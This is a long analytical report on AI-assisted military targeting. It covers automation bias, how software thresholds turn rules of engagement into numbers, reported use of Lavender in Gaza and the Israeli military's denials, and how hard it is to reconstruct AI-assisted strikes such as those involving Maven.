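Vestner expects AI to make the law of targeting more objective, because programmers have to turn open-ended legal terms into precise parameters. This could help accountability. If a command had a written policy of considering only buildings that score above 90 percent, an investigator could check whether staff had followed it, as investigators once could with the casualty cutoff. But if the threshold was chosen without regard to base rates, it could let through more civilian buildings than military ones, even though the records would show that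 staff had followed the policy.

### The Vincennes and the Patriot batteries

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should raise doubt. It can lead people to act on bad advice, or to overlook a problem because the machine did not flag it. Writers on the subject often cite two military disasters, but the two cases support opposite conclusions.

On July 3, 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The crew thought it was a fighter descending towards them, although the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly recorded that it was climbing.

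Heller reports two explanations. One is confirmation bias: the captain had tentatively decided that the aircraft was hostile and discounted the possibility that it was civilian, although this had occurred to members of the crew more than once. The other is undertrust, or giving a machine's correct information too little weight. On altitude, at least, the crew would have done better to rely on the system's data. The display probably contributed to the error. The ship's large screens did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so operators had to compare successive altitude readings under great stress. The Navy's inquiry recommended looking into adding that information.

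In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air defence battery shot down a British Tornado jet and killed its two crew members. The Patriot's software had classified the jet as a missile that homes in on radars. On April 2, Patriot missiles brought down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that the Patriot was largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. The board also pointed out that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in a region with some 60 Patriot units, so even very rare errors were likely to bring down a friendly aircraft.

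Telling operators to be more sceptical might have helped the Patriot crews who trusted a wrong classification in 2003, but it would probably have made things worse on the Vincennes in 1988, where the crew failed to use a correct reading. Heller notes that reminding people of a system's fallibility can make them trust it too little.

Neither case shows how often crews misjudge their machines, because the times when crews rightly trusted or overruled a machine rarely make the news. The crews also believed they were under attack and had only minutes to decide. Staff reviewing a fixed building weeks before a war are under less pressure, but they have no radio reply from a pilot or change in altitude that might correct a first impression.

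### Experiments on automation bias

Research outside combat has found automation bias in experts as well as novices, and in teams as well as individuals. According to Heller's review, warning people to verify the machine's answers does not prevent the bias. It grows as the machine becomes more reliable, and is typical of people handling several tasks at once. Much of this research comes from aviation and medicine, where the people at risk are passengers and patients. It cannot show how the bias changes when the people at risk are on the enemy's side.

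Michael Horowitz, the former official who worked on Directive 3000.09, and Lauren Kahn ran one of the largest experiments in a military setting, with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants judged whether aircraft were friendly or hostile, and could change their answers after receiving advice from a human analyst or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among people who knew the most. Answers also depended on the difficulty of the task and on how competent the adviser was said to be.

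This suggests that a short introductory course could make officers too trusting if it takes them from no knowledge to a little. But the participants were members of the public answering a survey. They had no training in identifying aircraft, no commander waiting for an answer and no prospect of killing anyone. The experiment is evidence about how familiarity with AI shapes trust, but it does not estimate how often a targeting officer would approve a wrong recommendation.

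Two older experiments tested trained military personnel, but without AI advice. In one, Patriot system operators judged aircraft that appeared on their screens one at a time. The aircraft behaved partly like a friend and partly like an enemy, and the researchers varied the order of these clues. Operators made more mistakes when the misleading clue came early, because they anchored on it and gave too little weight to accurate later information.

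The other experiment gave naval air-defence officers six scenarios of 18 minutes each, with radar emissions, flight schedules, radio messages and changes in altitude and airspeed. The officers ignored base rates and the reliability of each source, and they remembered more of the evidence that supported their conclusions. Experienced officers were as biased as trainees.

If a software label is the first thing a reviewer sees, it may anchor the reviewer's judgement in the same way. A command could easily test this by having some reviewers write down their own judgement before they see the label. Neither experiment reproduced the fear of combat, and both dealt with moving aircraft, so the results may not carry over to a file on a building.

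A more relevant experiment would give working targeting staff old target folders with known answers and plant errors in some of the AI recommendations. Researchers could compare how many errors the staff caught with the recommendation, without it, and with its date and source displayed beside it. The experiment could not reproduce the first night of a war, but it would measure how well staff catch errors, which is the purpose of requiring their approval.

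### Heller's comparison with people

Kevin Jon Heller, an international lawyer at the University of Copenhagen, thinks critics of military AI compare it with an idealized soldier who sees accurately, reasons well and controls fear and anger. Real soldiers stereotype people, anchor on first impressions and get tired. In a study Heller cites, 59 percent of severely sleep-deprived Norwegian cadets were willing to obey an order to shoot at people nobody could positively identify as combatants. Teaching people about their biases does little to remove those biases. Heller concludes that software will probably improve faster than soldiers.

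Heller would allow a state to use an autonomous weapon in a given situation only if the state proved that the weapon would comply with the law at least as well as human soldiers would.

Schwarz and Renic (2025), in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, object that the law was designed around human capacities and limits. Heller's (2025) reply to them and to Bo, *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, argues that the critics never explain why obeying the law always requires human judgement. Heller adds that their complaints about data and testing apply to soldiers too, since no exercise can prepare people for everything they will meet in battle or produce a realistic fear of death. Heller considers automation bias a problem only when the machine is wrong, since overruling it when it is right is what causes harm.

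Heller writes mainly about autonomous weapons, and more about bias and error than opacity, but the argument extends to an officer approving an AI recommendation. Nobody can look inside an analyst's head either, and people often can't say accurately why they reached a conclusion. Commanders also act on reports from informants they will never meet, and on intercepts from foreign agencies that keep their methods secret. It would be inconsistent to accept these sources and reject software only because its workings are hidden.

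Hidden workings alone are therefore a poor reason to reject a system. The point about automation bias is less convincing, because the approver is there to catch the machine's errors and doesn't know in advance where they are. In the city example, the system flags 95 civilian buildings and 45 real targets, so accepting every flag and rejecting every flag are both serious mistakes. A useful reviewer has to tell the two groups apart, which takes evidence beyond the score.

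Heller proposes moving most of the judgement to before any fighting, when people can decide calmly which targets are lawful and whether the weapon can handle the task at least as well as soldiers. Heller calls this "meaningful human certification", a phrase borrowed from the engineer M. L. Cummings. Certification is a good response to hidden inner workings, because testers can measure what a network does without knowing how it does it. But it covers a system's general performance, and would not have revealed that the database entry for one building in Minab was wrong. It also covers only a particular use, and a system's use can change. Assaad and Dorsey point out that Project Maven began as a tool for analysing video, and that operators later adapted it for targeting.

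### Questioning an analyst and questioning a model

Whether reliance on software is really like reliance on people depends on what a commander can do when a recommendation looks doubtful.

A commander can ask a human analyst to explain a judgement. The analyst may not know its true cause, but can usually cite something that others can check, such as military trucks parking at the site at night. A simple image classifier gives no explanation. A language model will give one, often fluently, but may leave out whatever actually drove its output. This matters less if the model has to link each claim to a dated image or report that a person can open, because the commander can then judge the evidence without relying on the model's explanation.

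Analysts also raise doubts without being asked. One raised a doubt before the Belgrade embassy bombing, and another recorded the change at the Minab site in 2019. Both warnings got lost, but an investigator could later find them. Software flags only the kinds of problems that someone has designed it to look for.

An independent second opinion is harder to get from software than from people. A commander can give the file to a second analyst with different experience, but a second copy of the same model will tend to repeat the first one's mistakes, and a different model trained on similar data may share many of them. Staff can more easily test which evidence a model's recommendation depended on, because they can run the model again with one piece removed, whereas an analyst can't forget evidence they have already seen. For example, if the model no longer identifies a building as a barracks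 after staff delete an old map label, they know the recommendation depended on that label.

A model's track record should be easier to establish than an analyst's. Testers can run the model on thousands of buildings whose use they already know, while a commander usually judges an analyst on a few remembered cases. But the model's record is useful only if it comes from similar places and the same version of the software. An analyst who moves to a new region knows that it is unfamiliar and can say so, whereas a model may give equally confident scores there. An update can also suddenly change the model's behaviour.

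Armed forces already have a method for grading reports from sources they cannot examine. NATO intelligence staffs give each report a letter from A to F for the reliability of the source and a number from 1 to 6 for the credibility of the information, because a reliable source can pass on a false story. A command could grade AI recommendations in the same way. The letter would depend on the software's measured error rate on similar buildings in the same region, and the number on whether independent, recent evidence supports its finding about the building in question. An officer who saw a good letter with a poor number would know that the software is usually right but that nobody had yet confirmed this finding.

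## Rules of engagement when a system applies them

The claim that existing processes carry over assumes that whoever applies an order can interpret it. But software can apply an order only after someone has turned it into measurements and numbers, and the choice of numbers determines much of what the order means.

### How soldiers interpret an order

The central terms in rules of engagement are deliberately open to interpretation. US standing rules let troops respond to "hostile intent", defined as the threat of imminent force, and "imminent" does not necessarily mean immediate. On the cards that US troops carried in Iraq in 2003, "positive identification" meant a reasonable certainty that a target was a legitimate military one. Neither definition includes a distance, a speed or a percentage.

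A sentry at a checkpoint has to use judgment where the rules of engagement are incomplete. If a car keeps moving after a warning, it may be carrying a bomb, or the driver may not have seen the sign. The sentry considers how fast the car is going, who is in the back seat and whether anyone has reported car bombs in the area that week. Armies prepare soldiers for this with practice scenarios, in which an instructor changes one detail and asks whether they would still fire. At the checkpoint, the sentry can also radio for advice, fire a warning shot or wait another second.

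*LAWS and the Law* (Schieman, 2022), a paper from the US Military Academy at West Point, gives three reasons why following a rule is harder than it looks. Rules come in many kinds, their words change meaning with the context, and applying one may take reasoning that draws on everything else a person knows. Suppose, for example, that an unmarked van stops beside wounded fighters after an air strike. The driver may be rescuing the wounded, whom the law protects, or recovering their weapons, as armed groups have often used such vehicles to do. A helicopter crew can't tell which from the van's appearance. They need to know the enemy's habits, the law on the wounded and the operation's purpose.

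Soldiers can also refuse orders, though an American soldier may do so only if the order is clearly unlawful. German soldiers may also refuse orders that violate human dignity or serve no official purpose. Few people refuse orders in the middle of a battle, and a frightened sentry may fire too early, so human interpretation doesn't guarantee a good result. But it gives several people a chance to notice that an order doesn't fit the situation.

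### Turning one rule into settings

A rule of engagement might let forces attack people they have positively identified as members of an armed group's military wing, provided the expected civilian harm is not excessive. A team building software to help apply this rule has to make five choices.

No sensor can detect membership in an armed group, so the team needs a stand-in that a sensor or database can record. +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation by the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham, cites examples from a book that the commander of Israel's intelligence Unit 8200 published under a pen name in 2021. They include sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often. Families who flee a war also change phones and move house. The team also needs examples of known members to train the software, and if it labels police officers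 as members, the software will flag people who behave like police officers.

The software then scores each person, and the team sets the minimum score at which a person counts as positively identified. The figures in this table are invented.

| Lowest score that counts | People marked | Militants | Civilians | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 1,000 | 900 | 100 | 10% |
| 80 | 2,000 | 1,500 | 500 | 25% |
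| 70 | 4,000 | 2,100 | 1,900 | 48% |

Lowering the threshold from 90 to 80 finds 600 more militants and marks 400 more civilians. Lowering it to 70 finds another 600 militants but marks another 1,400 civilians. Moving the threshold from 90 to 70 has the same effect as rewriting "reasonable certainty" as "slightly better than even odds". The command's lawyers would object if a general changed the wording that way, but an officer could move the threshold in seconds.

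The third choice is how much error to accept. The law sets no figure, and a sensible one depends on how the list will be used. If one name in ten is wrong, the list may still be useful for deciding whom to watch, but that error rate is far too high for deciding whose house to bomb. A command that builds a list for surveillance and later uses it for strikes has therefore changed the rule, even if the software is unchanged.

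The team must also set the number of civilian deaths to allow. Until 2018, the US military used a casualty cutoff to determine who had to approve a strike. Software can instead be set to treat every strike below the cutoff as acceptable, and then nobody weighs the expected deaths against the value of the particular target.

Finally, the team decides whether the software drops a target, refers it to a person or keeps it on the list when records conflict or data is missing. Additional Protocol I, which Israel has not joined, applies the presumption of civilian status to people as well as places. Software that keeps doubtful names on the list by default reverses that presumption.

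Lawyers and senior commanders normally review the wording of rules of engagement before a force receives them. When a system applies the rules, data scientists, contractors or the officer on shift may instead choose its settings. They may not realise that they are writing part of a rule, and their legal liability is unclear. Some officials have treated this as an acceptable form of control. C4ISRNET (2018), a defence technology outlet, described a British white paper's approach as almost "human-in-the-code", because designers would provide the human control through how they defined the rules of engagement and programmed the machine. The white paper did, however, say that operators must be able to comply with rules set by people.

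SIPRI (2023) found that states seem to agree that existing law lets people use autonomous functions to support legal judgements, but limits how far they can rely on them. Participants in SIPRI's workshop argued that some rules require judgements in context that nobody can translate into technical indicators. Even when rules can be translated, a command could keep control of their meaning by approving the system's settings together with the written rules and requiring the same signature to change either.

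### Lavender and the Gospel

The fullest public account of such settings in use comes from Gaza. +972's investigation relies mainly on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, whose claims Fortune (2024) could not verify. The officers described the Gospel, which marks buildings that militants allegedly use, and Lavender, which marks people. A third system, Where's Daddy?, alerts the military when a marked person arrives home. The Conversation relays an earlier +972 report that the Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, generates targets "almost automatically", but much more is publicly known about Lavender's settings.

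In earlier wars, the officers said, the military bombed people in their homes only if they were senior commanders and an officer had cross-checked the evidence on each one. After Hamas attacked Israel on October 7, 2023, the military made every member of Hamas's military wing a potential target, whatever their rank. People made that decision, which expanded the list from a few dozen names to tens of thousands, far too many to check in the old way.

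Lavender reportedly scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant, and at its peak it marked about 37,000 people. At first, staff used it only as an aid. About two weeks into the war, intelligence personnel checked a random sample of several hundred marked people by hand and found that it had correctly identified a link with Hamas in 90 percent of cases. The military then approved it for general use. After that, officers said, they were in effect told to treat a mark as an order, with no duty to look at the raw intelligence behind it.

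This figure is more useful than a general accuracy rate because it gives the share of marked people who really had the link. A 10 percent error rate among 37,000 people would mean about 3,700 wrong names. But Hamas ran Gaza's government as well as a military wing, so a police officer could have had the link and still been a civilian. One source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said the training data included civil defence workers and employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry.

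The sample also tested the system only at the threshold then in force. A senior officer whom +972 Magazine calls B. said that on days without enough high-scoring targets, "we attacked at a lower threshold", because superiors were shouting for more. He said that the number of targets depended on where staff set the threshold, and that a broader definition of an operative brought in police officers and civil defence personnel. Unless somebody took a new sample after each change, nobody knew how many of the additional names were wrong.

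B. said he spent about 20 seconds checking that each target was a man, and did this dozens of times a day. A woman's voice meant that the system had probably made a mistake, since the military wings have no women. The check could not reveal that a man was a civilian, such as someone using a phone that had once belonged to a militant. Checking 60 people this way would take 20 minutes, so lack of time does not fully explain why the check was so brief. According to B., the procedure no longer required anything more before staff estimated civilian harm.

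Two of the officers said that in the first weeks the military allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior operative, having previously allowed none. On several occasions it reportedly allowed more than 100 for a battalion or brigade commander. The military preferred unguided bombs for junior operatives, to save the expensive ones. An allowance based on rank doesn't account for what a junior fighter does, though the value of killing him depends on it. Nor does it account for the chance, roughly one in ten by the military's reported sample, that the target is not a fighter and the strike has no military value.

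Another source said that if an officer did not know whether the machine was right about a person, it was enough to know that its results were statistically acceptable, "so you go for it".

The demand for more targets came from Israel's political leadership, according to an Israeli newspaper's account of a cabinet meeting about 48 hours into the war. Ben Daniel (2026) repeats the account in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, a fiercely critical analysis. When the chief of staff reported that the army had struck 1,500 targets, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it was not 5,000, and the general answered that the army did not have that many approved targets. By November 10 the army said it had attacked 15,000, more than twice as many as in the whole of the 2014 war. Ben Daniel argues that AI helped close the gap. It may well have, but the decision to target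 every rank also helped, and would have lengthened the list whatever software the army used.

### What the Israeli military denies

The Israeli military told the Guardian in 2024 that Lavender is "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, and that the military uses no AI system that tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist.

The dispute revived in September 2026, when Abraham and Rachel Szor released a documentary named after NAZA, the military's acronym for the civilian deaths it expects from a strike. Abraham and Szor (2026), in *‘NAZA’*, say the film shows that the killing of Palestinian civilians was calculated and intentional. The IDF rejected the allegations on September 11, saying that nobody could verify who the witnesses were and that only people select and approve strikes. It gave a longer reply on October 1, which Ben Kimon (2026) sets out point by point in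 *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film*.

| Reported practice | Basis for the report | The military's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Lavender scored almost everyone in Gaza | Unnamed officers | It is a database that assists analysts |
| It marked about 37,000 people | Four unnamed officers | It is not a list of people approved for attack |
| 90 percent of a sample had a link with Hamas | Unnamed officers | No direct answer in these statements |
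| A 20-second check that the target was male | The male-only check from several unnamed officers, the time from B. | Analysts must examine each target independently |
| 15 or 20 civilian deaths allowed per junior operative | Two unnamed officers | Directives never gave automatic authorisation for a fixed number |

Several of these answers concern what binding directives require, whereas the officers described what their units did. Both could be true, since a unit under pressure might only listen to a voice even when a directive requires an independent examination.

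The denial that any AI predicts who is a terrorist is harder to accept. +972 obtained footage of a 2023 lecture in which the head of Unit 8200's data science and AI centre described a tool that found "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. "We rank the results and determine the threshold", he said, adding that people take the final decisions. The lecture concerned a 2021 operation and may not have been about Lavender, but the footage is evidence that does not depend on an anonymous witness.

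The film draws on 24 anonymous testimonies, according to i24NEWS's *IDF disputes allegations in documentary NAZA as it becomes available to watch* (2026). Some of the witnesses may be the officers who spoke to Abraham in 2024, so the two sets of testimony may not be independent. A military official told i24NEWS in September that targeting has seven stages and that the interviewees served only in the first. The Guardian, which put the film online on December 7, replied that some interviewees had taken part in several stages, including final approval, and that it had checked their testimony against leaked classified documents.

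Outside assessments are mostly critical. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools the Israeli military uses in Gaza rely on faulty data and inexact approximations. *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), an interview with the researchers Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak, argues that Lavender violates the law of war. That conclusion can be no more reliable than the reports of how staff used the system.

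*The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from RUSI, a British defence think tank, says outsiders can't fully judge those reports without access to the systems, but finds the evidence points to speed more than accuracy. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) observes that the military does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale. In the military's favour, The Jerusalem Post's *Israel’s AI in Gaza, unpacking the claims of NAZA documentary* includes an interview on how AI helps it estimate and reduce civilian harm. Some software could reduce the harm from each strike while other software increases the number of strikes.

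As of December 7, the military had not said how often officers overrode AI recommendations. That figure would be a fair test of the two accounts. If the sample was right and officers examined each name properly, they should have rejected roughly one in ten. A rejection rate near zero would support the unnamed officers' account.

### Who exercises judgement as more is delegated

When AI recommends and a person decides, the approving officer is supposed to interpret the rules, and no attack happens without that officer's approval. But Blanchard and Bruun note that a decision to use force can originate in earlier phases of targeting, when staff identify targets and draw up lists. On the unnamed officers' account of Lavender, the people who chose the training data and the threshold had already judged who was a militant, and the approving officer checked only whether the target's voice was a man's.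 A person can therefore authorise every strike, as the Israeli military says, without answering the rule's most important question, whether the target is a militant.

In a second arrangement, reportedly envisaged in the revised US targeting doctrine, AI starts an action and a person monitors it. The software makes the first interpretation, and the person has to notice if it is wrong and step in before it takes effect. The action continues unless the person intervenes, so a monitor who hesitates may let an attack go ahead. At a checkpoint, by contrast, a sentry's hesitation gives a driver time to stop. Intervening late does little harm when the software has only sent a drone to take another look at a building. Designers could let such steps start automatically and still require a person to confirm any step that leads directly to the use of a weapon.

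Lavender is formally a decision support system, but staff may have used it more like this second kind. B. said they put everything into automated systems, and that once a marked man was at home he "immediately became a target". Staff still examined the expected civilian harm and the air force still carried out the strike, but as B. described these later steps, neither rechecked whether the man was a militant.

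Once an autonomous weapon is activated, nobody interprets the rules of engagement. Blanchard and Bruun note that an operator may be able to override the weapon, but that it otherwise matches what its sensors detect to a target profile people programmed in advance. Article 36's *Target profiles* (2020) describes a sequence of sensing, analysis and force, within an "envelope" of time and space in which no person engages with the process. Israel's Harpy, for example, circles over an area a person has chosen and attacks radars whose signals match its profile.

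The people who wrote that profile and the commander who chose the area and the time make every judgement in advance. They have to consider whether a civilian radar in the area could give off a similar signal, which a soldier could consider on the spot. They also have to consider whether the crew of the targeted radar might try to surrender, because a weapon that recognises only radar signals would not detect a white flag.

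### The case for fixed limits

Armed forces have let machines apply narrow rules since the Second World War. CNAS (2021), a Washington think tank, traces the practice in the United States to the Mk-24 "Fido", an air-dropped torpedo that homed in on sound. Missile defence systems now work within limits that serve as rules of engagement. A commander switches on an automatic mode for a set period, in a set part of the sky, against objects that move like missiles. When several missiles are seconds away, no crew could interpret a written order afresh for each one, and everyone the system protects could die if it were switched off.

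A machine also applies its limits the same way after a bad week as before it. B. said he trusted a statistical mechanism much more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier, and that everyone in his unit had lost people on October 7. Commanders can tighten a setting for every unit at once, whereas a new written order may reach some units late and confuse others.

Engineers can write limits in a form that people can read and computers can check. Brutzman, Blais and colleagues, from the Naval Postgraduate School and the defence company Raytheon, express a robot's mission and its constraints in a command language that they can validate and then translate into working code. Software that has only learned from examples of lawful attacks may usually give the right answer without containing the rule in any form that a lawyer could read or amend.

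These arguments are strongest when the stand-in closely matches what the rule is about. Few civilian objects fly like a ballistic missile, so speed and path identify the threat well, though not always. In 2003 a Patriot battery's software classified a British jet as a missile. Membership of a military wing has no comparable signature. The envelope is also much larger. A ship's defences cover the sky around it during an attack, whereas Lavender reportedly drew on data about most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents for weeks.

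A system that applies rules consistently also applies a bad setting to every case, so a score that treats a change of phone as suspicious affects everyone who has changed phones. B. said the machine "did it coldly", and that this made it easier. He meant this partly as praise, since a machine doesn't take revenge, but the coldness may also have made people less reluctant to go ahead. Another officer told +972 he was very surprised to be asked to bomb a house to kill a low-ranking soldier, and nicknamed such people "garbage targets". Nothing in his account suggests that his surprise led anyone to reconsider the policy.

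A command can get much of the benefit of software's consistency by using software to enforce limits that prevent attacks. Software could block every strike on a site on the no-strike list until a named commander lifts the block. The block would sometimes delay a lawful attack, which the commander could then allow.

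## Reconstructing the decision after a strike

Investigators can't judge a person's conduct until they know what that person did and knew at the time. If software helped choose the target, they also need to know what the software did. The claim that existing accountability processes carry over depends on investigators being able to find out both.

### What investigators rely on

An officer investigating a conventional strike interviews the people involved, reads their orders and messages, and watches the video from the aircraft. An article in Just Security on how AI affects such inquiries also lists weapon samples, eyewitnesses, and reports from charities and local news outlets as evidence. The law of war does not list the evidence a state must collect, so states largely decide for themselves how thoroughly to investigate.

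A radio recording can correct a pilot's memory of when the order to fire came, but only the pilot can explain why the building seemed hostile. In March 2026, a US official said the Minab inquiry would also include interviews with everyone involved, from planners to those who carried out the strike, according to NPR's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026).

Now suppose software flagged the warehouse that turned out to be a clinic. Investigators need to know which version of the model was running, since an update can change its answers, and what minimum score the staff had set. They need the data as it stood that day, including the old map label that somebody may since have corrected. They need to see what the reviewer's screen showed, including any date or warning, and what it left out, such as "clinic" as a close second choice. They also need to know which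 images the reviewer opened, what the reviewer typed and when the reviewer approved the target.

Investigators can learn very little of this from interviews, because the reviewer never saw the second choice or the version number and, after approving hundreds of targets, may not remember this one.

### Why a target ranked high

An officer can truthfully say that a target was at the top of the list without knowing why it ranked there. Suppose software uses an invented formula that scores each target out of ten on three things. The threat it poses counts for 50 percent of the total, confidence in its identification for 30 percent, and how easily a weapon can reach it for 20 percent.

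| Target | Threat | Confidence | Weapon within reach | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse, on the day | 4 | 9 | 10 | 6.7 |
| Radar site, on the day | 8 | 5 | 3 | 6.1 |
| Warehouse, a week later | 4 | 9 | 3 | 5.3 |

The warehouse comes first because a ship with suitable missiles is nearby, even though the radar site is twice as threatening. If an investigator asks why, the officer will probably say, sincerely but wrongly, that the warehouse came first because it was an important target.

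An engineer with the saved scores can work out the real reason in a minute when the formula is as simple as this one. With a trained model, engineers would have to rerun the ranking, changing one input at a time, which they can do only if somebody kept the inputs and the model.

### Running the system again

Running the software again after a strike tests the original decision only if the conditions are the same. In the example, rerunning the same software with the same settings a week later puts the radar site first because the ship has left.

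In the Minab case, rerunning the software could mislead investigators. Palantir has since added a function to Maven that looks for stale intelligence, and somebody has presumably corrected the school's database entry. If investigators ran the current system on the old entry, it might produce a warning that nobody saw in February, and they could wrongly conclude that the staff had ignored it. If they ran it on the corrected entry, it might never propose the site.

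A language model's output is also hard to reproduce. Models usually choose each word partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. Even with that randomness switched off, small differences in how computers round numbers can change the text. If investigators run a model 100 times and 30 of its summaries leave out the date of the intelligence, they learn that it was prone to this mistake, but not whether it made the mistake on the day. They also need the version that was used, which may no longer be available. The Pentagon has moved to replace Claude, which was working within Maven when the war began, so a repeat test would require someone to have kept that version.

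Image classifiers are easier to test because the same version will normally give the same picture the same label. But old test results are a poor substitute for the saved version. Holland Michel (2024) warns in *The Accountability Surface of Militaries Using Automated Technologies* that a system that was predictable when testers approved it can gradually become unpredictable in use.

### What logs can record

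None of this makes software worse evidence than a person, because people reshape their memories to fit what they later learn. Investigators could learn more about a decision from a good log than they learned from many of the witnesses at Kunduz.

A log could show, for example, that a reviewer opened the target folder for 40 seconds and never looked at the latest image, or that a named officer dismissed an on-screen warning that the intelligence was old. The officer who had doubts about the Belgrade target telephoned colleagues, and investigators had to piece together who heard what. If an analyst types the same doubt into a shared system, the system can record who read it. Just Security accepts that AI could strengthen inquiries in this way, and suggests that regular audits of the software could make accountability part of an institution's routine.

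Logs also give an incomplete record of what people read and thought. A folder may stay open for ten minutes while the officer is on the phone, so the logged time is better evidence that the officer could have read it than that the officer did. People who know that the software saves every comment may also start voicing their doubts in the corridor instead. Investigators would still need interviews, but they could use the logs to begin with precise questions.

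The case for logs is convincing about what armed forces could do, but the public record of actual strikes is much less encouraging.

### A strike that Central Command could not match to Maven

On the night of February 2, 2024, US forces attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. One strike hit a parked car in Iraq and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student standing a few metres away. That month Schuyler Moore, Central Command's chief technology officer, told Bloomberg that computer vision had helped identify threats for the strikes. The military later accepted that it had killed al-Rawi by mistake and sent his family a letter of condolence.

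Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), a joint investigation with The Independent by a group that monitors civilian harm, reports two answers a Central Command spokesperson gave when reporters asked whether AI had caused the error. The spokesperson first said that a comprehensive internal investigation had found no indication of AI at any point in the targeting process, then said the command had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the strikes Moore had described.

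The first answer is reassuring only if the records would have shown the use of AI, and the second suggests that they would not. Airwars has reviewed hundreds of US civilian harm assessments and found that they did not examine the technology used to choose the target. But a press officer's statement is weak evidence of what the military's computers contain, and logs showing whether AI was used may exist somewhere the press officer never checked.

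An investigator would at least know to ask about the software if AI-generated intelligence carried a label that stayed attached when staff copied it into a target folder. In 2025 the director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which supplies US satellite intelligence, said the agency had created a standard notice for such products.

### Barisha

During the 2019 al-Baghdadi raid, Maven picked out a vehicle near the Syrian village of Barisha. NPR investigated the attack after the US military rejected the claim of the survivor, Barakat. The military then opened a second review but never released the results.

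Shabibi (2026) explains in *Maven's dawn*, the Airwars version of his study of early Maven use, that Maven's part in the attack became public only in 2026, when the journalist Katrina Manson described it in her book *Project Maven*. For about seven years, Barakat and the reporters who took up his case did not know that software was involved, so they could not ask what it had displayed. The reviewers inside the military may have known about the software.

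Nothing published shows that Maven made an error at Barisha, since there really was a vehicle. The important questions are why the commander took the people in it for a threat, and whether anything on the screen contributed to that belief. If Maven only drew a box marked "vehicle", the inference was entirely human, but if it also ranked the vehicle as a threat, investigators would have had a second judgement to examine.

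### Somalia before and after Maven

Shabibi's study also compares US strikes in Somalia in the two years before and the two years after December 2017, when, according to Manson's reporting, Maven arrived at a base there. The figures come from Airwars, which has tracked alleged US strikes in the country since 2007. The deaths per strike below are calculated from the counts in Bot Mutiny's summary of the study, *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026).

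| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

The minimum count of civilian deaths rose by 54. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so roughly 35 of the additional deaths come from the larger number of strikes and the other 19 from more deaths per strike. The share of strikes that harmed civilians rose from about nine in 64 to a little over 30 in 153, but with numbers this small, the difference could be due to chance.

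The study cannot show that Maven caused either increase, and Shabibi does not claim that it did. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Until then, forces needed near certainty that the target was present and that they would not harm civilians. The administration loosened those rules and let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. Any of these changes could have increased strikes and deaths without AI.

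Evidence about the software's quality is also indirect. Manson reports that the first Maven models detected objects with less than 30 percent accuracy in new terrain under uncertain conditions, and sometimes less than 10 percent. But engineers first trained Maven on thousands of hours of drone footage from Somalia, so it may have done better there. Palantir told the reporters that Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians. Shabibi found no sign of reduced harm, but this proves little because the data could hardly have shown a small improvement either.

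Bot Mutiny quotes Shabibi as explaining that the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, so establishing AI's role in enough cases to draw significant conclusions is "nigh impossible". If each strike record showed whether Maven had contributed, researchers could compare assisted and unassisted strikes from the same months, under the same rules. That would be a far better test than comparing the years before and after 2017.

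Africa Command, which runs the Somalia campaign, has become less open since. The command logged 14 allegations of civilian casualties in Somalia in 2018 and judged two credible, but did not publish those judgements, according to a document that The Intercept (2019) obtained through a records request. In 2025 the command stopped sharing casualty estimates and civilian harm assessments, according to *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (DeCamp, 2026), published on a site that opposes US military intervention.

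### Secrecy, contractors and commands that investigate themselves

Armed forces have good reasons to keep some evidence secret, since an enemy who learned which vehicles Maven fails to recognise would use those vehicles. That is a reason to restrict the evidence to people with security clearance, but in the Minab case even they had trouble getting it. Cohen's sources told CNN that Central Command had "locked down" what investigators learned from interviews, so only a handful of officers could read it. Commanders who were still attacking Iran could have used the information to avoid another mistake.

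A private company may hold some of the evidence. Investigators might need Palantir's record of what Maven displayed, or a copy of a language model that its developer regards as a trade secret. Whether they can get these depends on the contract's terms on logs, old versions and access, and few such contracts are public. Palantir has said there is no evidence that its software was at fault at Minab. An investigator who needs Palantir's engineers to interpret the logs can't check that statement independently.

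The investigators also need unusual technical skills. A senior officer who knows how a strike should run may not know that a model's version matters, and so would not ask for it before an update replaced it. An engineer could help, but even the Pentagon division that supports responsible AI is short of staff.

Finally, the command that carried out the strike usually controls the inquiry. For the Minab inquiry, the Pentagon appointed a general from outside Central Command, which was an improvement. But the general submitted the findings to Central Command, and Cohen reports that Central Command kept them. Holland Michel argues that accountability procedures hidden from public view are unlikely to work and tend to weaken over time.

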